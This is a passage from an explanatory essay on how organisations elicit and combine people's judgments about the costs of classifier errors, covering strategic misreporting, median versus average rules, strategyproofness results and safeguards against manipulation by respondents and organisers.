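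Suppose the answers are consistent with any cost ratio between 3 and 15. The table gives the total error costs of A and B on two scales. On the first, the costs of a false negative and a false positive add up to 1, and on the second, a false positive always costs 1.

| | Costs add up to 1: ratio 3 | Costs add up to 1: ratio 15 | False positive costs 1: ratio 3 | False positive costs 1: ratio 15 |
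|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Classifier B | 65 | 31 | 260 | 500 |

Classifier A has the better worst case when the costs are scaled to add up to 1 (50 against 65), but B has the better worst case on the other scale (500 against 800). The doctor's answers and the classifiers' errors are the same on both scales, so the choice of classifier depends on a scaling convention that she never saw.

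Vayanos and colleagues also consider minimising regret, the difference between the cost of the chosen option and the cost of the best option under the true weights. On the scale where the costs add up to 1, A could be worse than B by at most 19 units, and B could be worse than A by at most 15, so this criterion favours B. It also favours B on the other scale, though the two scales need not agree in general.

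Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on 193 crowdworkers in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Participants compared policies for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each policy was described by outcomes such as life-years saved and survival by age. Everyone answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. The software recommended a policy from each set of answers, and participants said which of the two they preferred.

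Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 (61%) chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 (39%) chose the one from the random questions, which shows that better questions help. The comparison doesn't test worst-case optimisation itself, because the software used it to make both recommendations. Each person also made the final choice only once, and some might have reversed it the next day. The options were hospital policies, so it is unknown whether the method works as well for classifiers.

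### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose one person sees the same pair ten times and chooses A five times, then B five times, while another alternates between A and B. Both have a response stability of 50 per cent, because the formula ignores the order of the answers. The first pattern suggests a change of mind, and the second looks like noise or indifference. An analyst should keep the dates of the answers and look for a lasting shift before averaging them.

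Such shifts are hard to interpret. Among Keswani and colleagues' 404 participants, those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to use their later answers, or they might have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Participants who were unstable on both measures changed their weights more. The researchers report that this group's total change rose strongly across sessions, but a running total of changes can't fall, so we can't tell much from the rise alone about whether these people were moving towards a settled view.

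A person can also give inconsistent answers because she holds a consistent principle about the rule as a whole. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants an automated rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Her answer about any one pair depends on what the rule does in other cases, which the question leaves out, so she may seem to contradict herself. Asking people to compare whole classifiers avoids some of this problem, but an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't show how errors are divided between groups.

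Choices alone can't show which of these explanations is right, so analysts need to ask people for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people their inconsistent answers. Flanigan and Si propose that people first describe in words how the rule should behave, then explain their choices as they make them. Writing rules helped one of the food charity's volunteers resolve such an inconsistency. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) argues that indecision can be a sign of unresolved moral conflict and a reason to deliberate further.

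Deliberation can resolve a contradiction without revealing what the person wanted beforehand. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If a doctor's answers become consistent after an hour's discussion, she may have discovered a ratio she already held or formed a new one. A new ratio could still be a better basis for a classifier than her first reaction, provided she heard good arguments on both sides.

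Sometimes she will stay undecided because her ratio really is close to 5, and she would be content with either A or B. But the people affected do care which is chosen, as Boerstler and colleagues point out about kidney patients.

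## How respondents and organisers can steer the result

People who care which classifier an organisation chooses have a reason to distort their answers. Most of the methods described so far treat answers as honest, if sometimes mistaken. The organisers may also prefer a particular result, and they decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

### Exaggerating to move an average

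Suppose five members of a hospital committee want thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the hospital uses the average. If everyone is honest, the result is 0.3. But the member who wants 0.5 can report 1.0, which moves the average to 0.4. If the hospital uses the median, or middle answer, the result stays at 0.3.

The other members can exaggerate too. Once the average is 0.4, the three who want less than that will all report 0. The member who wants 0.4 then has to report 1.0 to keep the average there. No member can then get a result they prefer by changing their report. But the hospital now sees three zeros and two ones, although no two members' real views were more than 0.4 apart.

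Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove that strategic voting under averaging leads to a single outcome, given by a median formula. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (2011), they calculate how far this outcome can be from the average of honest votes in a large group.

Averaging cost ratios is riskier than averaging thresholds, because a ratio has no upper limit. The committee's five thresholds correspond to ratios of 9, 4, 2.3, 1.5 and 1, which average 3.6. If the member with a ratio of 9 reports 36, the average rises to 9 and she gets the threshold she wanted, 0.1. If the hospital averages thresholds instead, the most she can do is report 0, which lowers the result from 0.3 to 0.28.

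### Why the median works for a threshold

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Choosing the median of the thresholds people report is strategyproof because each person likes a threshold less the further it is, in either direction, from the one they prefer.

To see why, take a member whose ideal threshold is t\*. Scale her costs so that a false positive costs t\* and a false negative costs 1 − t\*. Now suppose the hospital raises its threshold just past t, so that it stops flagging patients with a risk of t. For each of these patients, the expected cost of a miss goes up by t × (1 − t\*) and the expected cost of a false alarm goes down by (1 − t) × t\*. The net change is

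t × (1 − t\*) − (1 − t) × t\* = t − t\*.

This is negative when t is below t\* and positive when t is above it, so her total expected cost falls until the threshold reaches t\* and rises afterwards. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The committee's median is 0.3. The member who wants 0.5 can change it only by reporting less than 0.3, which would move the result further from what she wants. The members who want 0.1 and 0.2 can change it only by reporting more than 0.3, which would also move it further from what they want. The member who wants 0.3 already has it.

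In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof among those that treat all respondents alike and whose results never jump suddenly (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, 2019). Every such strategyproof rule adds some fixed, made-up answers ("phantoms") to the real ones and takes the median of them all.

The argument assumes that the scores are calibrated. If patients who score 0.4 are less likely to be ill than those who score 0.3, the harm a member assigns to the errors could fall, rise and fall again as the threshold goes up. The argument also assumes that members care only about the errors. A member who wants equal false positive rates across groups could prefer both a low threshold and a high one to those in between.

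A member of an even-sized committee can also steer the result if the hospital takes the midpoint of the two middle answers. If four members want 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, honest answers give 0.3, but the member who wants 0.4 can raise the result to 0.35 by reporting 0.5. Always taking the lower of the two middle answers removes this incentive.

### Several weights at once

A ranking score like the one for donated lungs needs weights that add up to 100, but the medians of respondents' weights usually don't. The simplest fix is to scale the medians up or down. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example in which this scaling lets someone manipulate the result. The table uses the paper's numbers with invented attributes.

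| | Urgency | Survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 wants | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 wants | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Person 3 wants | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Person 4 wants | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Person 5 wants | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Median scaled to 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

Suppose person 1 instead reports 35, 35 and, for distance, 30. The medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling them to sum to 100 doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, which is exactly what she wanted.

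Freeman and colleagues found a better repair, which adds phantom answers for each weight and moves them all upwards together until the medians add up to the right total. Nobody can then gain by lying, provided that people judge a result by adding up the differences between its weights and their ideal ones. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that many analyses of such rules assume some measure of distance, and examines which assumptions people's choices support. Adding up the differences seems a doubtful assumption for organ allocation, because a patient who lives far from most donors may care about the weight on distance and hardly at all about how the rest is divided.

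The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, rules out a general solution. If people may rank three or more possible winners in any order, and the rule picks one winner without using chance, then either the rule always follows one particular person or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. A committee choosing only between classifiers A and B can avoid this problem with a majority vote. Thresholds avoid it because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings. For example, nobody whose favourite is 0.1 would prefer 0.5 to 0.3.

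The theorem does apply to the Borda rule. In the earlier example with two voters, one ranks the options a > b > c and the other ranks them b > c > a, and b wins with 3 points. The first voter can report a > c > b instead:

- a: 2 + 0 = 2
- b: 0 + 2 = 2
- c: 1 + 1 = 2

b's win has become a three-way tie. If ties go to the first option in alphabetical order, the first voter gets her favourite. If a lottery breaks them, she might end up with c, so lying is worthwhile only if she values b less than halfway between c and a.

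Larger groups can do the same thing to greater effect. Suppose 100 stakeholders rank ten classifiers. 89 of them prefer P first and Q second, and the other 11 reverse the two. If everyone ranks honestly, P wins by 889 points to 811. If the 11 put P last, its score falls to 801 and Q wins. Under these rankings, a group can overturn everyone else's first choice if its share of the stakeholders exceeds one divided by the number of options. If P and Q were the only options, the 11 could not change the result.

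Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that fitting a single random utility model to people's pairwise comparisons ranks the options in the same order as the Borda rule, so an analyst can run a Borda count without meaning to. They also prove that under this rule, a group's size does not limit what it can achieve by lying. They propose a method that chooses options by lottery and caps the probability a group can secure for its favourite, based on the group's share of the population. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because people can still gain by lying, and a hospital may not want to choose its classifier by lottery.

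### Minorities and the price of strategyproofness

Strategyproof rules also have disadvantages. For example, a median can ignore a minority completely. If 70 people want a threshold of 0.1 and 30 want 0.5, the median is 0.1, as if the 30 hadn't taken part. The average of honest answers is 0.22. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the 70 report 0 and the 30 report 1, the lowest and highest possible thresholds, so the average is 0.3. Averaging thresholds can therefore protect a minority even when everybody lies, and Renault and Trannoy give conditions under which it does.

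Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging whole sets of weights is much worse for minorities. They analyse how Noothigattu and colleagues averaged people's weights to combine their answers about self-driving cars. Multiplying all of someone's weights by the same number doesn't change any of her choices, so her preferences can be drawn as an arrow, and only its direction matters.

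Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about how many lives a car saves, and 30 per cent care only about the ages of the people saved. The arrows representing their preferences are at right angles. Under Feffer and colleagues' assumption that differences between options are equally likely in every direction, the two groups disagree on half of all pairs of options. The average arrow is 23 degrees from the majority's and 67 degrees from the minority's. The minority then gets its way in 23/90 of the disputed cases, or 26 per cent, which is less than its 30 per cent share of the population. If the arrows were 150 degrees apart, the minority would get its way in only 13 per cent of disputed cases.

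These figures assume the groups report honestly. If they report strategically, the majority can point its arrow 25 degrees to the other side, which exactly cancels the minority's influence. The limit at 0 prevented this with thresholds. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things, they never settle. The model treats everyone in a group as identical and assumes that people know what the other group wants, but Feffer and colleagues argue that more realistic assumptions wouldn't remove the problem.

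Two alternatives are strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by lying about her preferred weights. The first takes the median of each weight separately, but the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and uses her weights. This gives the minority its fair share on average, but it leaves an important policy to chance and ignores everyone else's answers.

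Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train chatbots and other AI systems on people's pairwise comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic person can make the result of one such method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, one person who disagrees strongly with everybody else pulls the system her way by exaggerating how much she cares about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

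With k people, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average benefit in the worst case. For 23 stakeholders, as in the food charity's algorithm, that is about 4 per cent. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or only ever choose between two fixed options. In some cases, either kind of method gives a terrible result for nearly everyone.

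Typical cases may be much better than the worst one. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and judges options cautiously to allow for uncertainty. It is approximately strategyproof, and the remaining incentive to lie roughly halves when each person answers four times as many questions. However, it requires a system that can vary each feature of the result independently, which a decision classifier can't do with its errors because its false positives and false negatives trade off.

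### What transplant centres might gain

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that the American transplant network should expect strategic answers when it consults people about weights. The network used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) for its lung score and is developing a similar score for hearts.

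Anagnostides and colleagues' best evidence concerns patient data. In 2018, a new rule for heart transplants gave relatively high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart. The share of transplant patients who had been on one rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. The researchers consider this gaming, although they acknowledge that doctors may sometimes be correcting for a crude rule that underestimates how ill a patient is.

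Anagnostides and colleagues infer their claim about the consultations from participants' incentives, and don't identify any respondent who gave a false answer. A small rural hospital would gain if organs could travel further, while an urban one would lose, so each has a reason to misstate how important distance is. Patients and their families have a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever attribute would help them. Hospitals may also lobby over which attributes to include, for example by pushing for one-year survival instead of five-year survival if it makes their results look better.

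Anagnostides and colleagues point to a preliminary survey about hearts that gave previous living donors a weight of 13.9 per cent. They think the weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients. But respondents could honestly believe that donors deserve something in return, and AHP doesn't allow a weight of zero. Anagnostides and colleagues also note that rewarding donors could encourage more people to donate other organs.

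AHP lets people exaggerate. Someone who rates urgency 9 times as important as each of five other attributes, and rates those five as equal, gives urgency 9/14, or 64 per cent, of the weight. How much this changes the result depends on who else takes part. In the lung exercise, six groups had equal influence. Eight like-minded colleagues joining the eight or so laboratory professionals would have had about half of that group's influence, or about 8 per cent of the total. If they had joined the roughly 86 hospital staff instead, they would have had about 1.4 per cent of the total.

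### How often people misreport

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have documented a real case of a stakeholder misreporting preferences to change the objective of a decision classifier. This may be partly because misreporting is hard to detect. Researchers rarely know what respondents really want, so they usually can't tell a lie from an unusual opinion.

Laboratory experiments can detect dishonest votes because the researchers assign each person's preferences. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 people vote in groups of five on how to divide a budget between three projects, and paid each person more the closer the result was to an ideal division assigned to them. When the result was the average of the votes, people often voted for extreme divisions, at least when it was easy to see that this would earn them more. None of the 288 results matched what honest votes would have produced.

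Under the scaled median, 13.5 per cent of the results matched. Many people misreported even when honesty would have served them equally well, so a rule that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee it. But nobody in person 1's position in the table above found the trick that would have given her exactly what she wanted. The scaled median also left people better off on average than the mean did.

In a field experiment reported in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to vote on how to divide €100 per group between a campus bike workshop and a garden. Some groups used the average of the votes and others used the median. Strategic behaviour was "much less prevalent in the field" than laboratory data had suggested, and the choice of rule did not significantly affect turnout.

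The students had little to gain personally, like most people who take part in studies of error costs. A crowdworker comparing imaginary kidney patients, for example, has no reason to lie. But a hospital has a reason to lie if its income depends on a weight, and the change in balloon pump use suggests that some hospitals respond strongly to incentives. It therefore seems reasonable to trust anonymous respondents who have no stake and to be more careful with organised ones who have a lot to gain.

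### What organisers control

Organisers can change the result without lying. They can encourage particular people to take part, as happened in the lung exercise, or choose the range of numbers offered to respondents, as in the cancer screening surveys. They also decide whether a question uses counts or percentages, and they can keep rebuilding a model until the balance of errors suits them, as Philadelphia's probation department did.

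Most of these decisions had innocent reasons, and the organisers may not have known how their choices would affect the result. But an organiser who did know could use the same freedom to steer the result.

Strategyproof rules don't protect against this. If the committee member who wants a threshold of 0.5 brings two colleagues who agree with her, the median rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though all seven answers are honest. The organiser can also change the result by choosing the phantoms. For the original committee, placing three at 0 and three at 1 gives the ordinary median of 0.3, while spacing the six evenly from 0 to 1 gives 0.4. Both rules are strategyproof, and Freeman and colleagues show that evenly spaced phantoms have the advantage of dividing a budget in proportion to support when each person wants all of it to go to one of two projects.

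Choosing when to stop the survey can affect the result just as much. Suppose people's cost ratios are spread symmetrically around 5, the ratio at which classifiers A and B are equally good. A survey of any fixed size is then equally likely to favour either. But suppose an organiser who prefers B checks the average ratio after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 answers, and stops as soon as it is above 5. The survey will then favour B about 75 per cent of the time.

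Finally, the organiser chooses how to combine the answers. The ten people in Ali and colleagues' breast cancer study had ratios from 1.8 to 31. Here are three ways to turn these ratios into one threshold.

| Rule | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average the thresholds | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| Take the median | 6.5 | 13.3% |
| Average the cost ratios | 10.5 | 8.7% |

All three are defensible. If patients' risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the last rule would flag 68 more patients per 1,000 than the first, and about 8 of those 68 would have cancer.

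The organiser could also justify leaving out the two people with a ratio of 31, because the search measured their ratios least precisely. The median ratio would fall only to 6.1, but the average ratio would fall from 10.5 to 5.4. The average threshold would rise to 18.6 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.4. That is below 5, so an organisation that averaged thresholds would choose classifier A instead of B.

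### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is for the organiser to publish the questions, the sample size, the reasons for excluding people and the rule for combining answers before anyone responds. This prevents the organiser from stopping when the result looks favourable, or choosing between the three rules in the table after seeing what each one gives. An organiser who can guess people's answers can still choose the most favourable rule beforehand, so somebody else should review the plan.

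Fixed rules may also make answers more informative. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) model a person who reports private information to a system's owner, who then decides what to do with it. In their simplest case, the owner's ideal result can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the person always wants a result that is higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is at least 0.25, the owner expects so much exaggeration that the reports have no influence. An official who promises only to "take views into account" puts respondents in a similar position.

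Knowing the rule helps people who want to manipulate the result, but they also need to know how others will vote. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, groups reached the outcome predicted for strategic players 14 per cent of the time when people knew each other's preferences, and 5 per cent when they didn't. This is a reason to publish the rule before the consultation and keep the answers secret until it closes.

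After that, the organiser should publish the raw answers. Anyone can calculate the figures in the table above because Ali and colleagues reported each person's weights. If they had given only an average, nobody could have checked what difference the rule made. The data should include people who dropped out and people the organiser excluded. Removing names may not protect members of a small group, such as the eight laboratory professionals. People who expect their employer to recognise their answers might change them. Raw answers also can't show who was never invited or which options were missing.

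Independent recruitment deals with the first of these gaps. If an outside body selects participants at random, neither the organiser nor an interest group can fill the sample with supporters. The transplant network instead let anyone take part in its exercises. However, a purely random sample would contain hardly any lung patients or people in jail awaiting trial. The outside body would have to sample such groups separately, and somebody would have to decide how much influence each group gets. In WeBuildAI, participants proposed each group's share of influence, but the researchers had already decided who would participate.

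A sensitivity report shows how the result changes under other reasonable rules and exclusions. In the breast cancer example, it would show that B is better than A under all three rules when everyone is included. Anyone who wanted to choose A would have to justify averaging the thresholds as well as excluding two people. If the hospital had to choose a threshold rather than choose between A and B, the report would show a range from 8.7 to 18.6 per cent, and the hospital would have to explain its choice within that range.

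The report should also say how far one person could have moved the result. In small groups, the median can be less stable than the mean. In the field experiment with students, one student's participation moved the median by €7.90 on average and the mean by €4.48. To test for manipulation, analysts can have a computer search for a false answer that would have moved the result in the respondent's favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) warns that a weak search can make a rule look safe when a stronger search would find such answers.

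None of these safeguards gives respondents power over later changes, such as the transplant network board's decision in 2025 to give more weight to efficiency.
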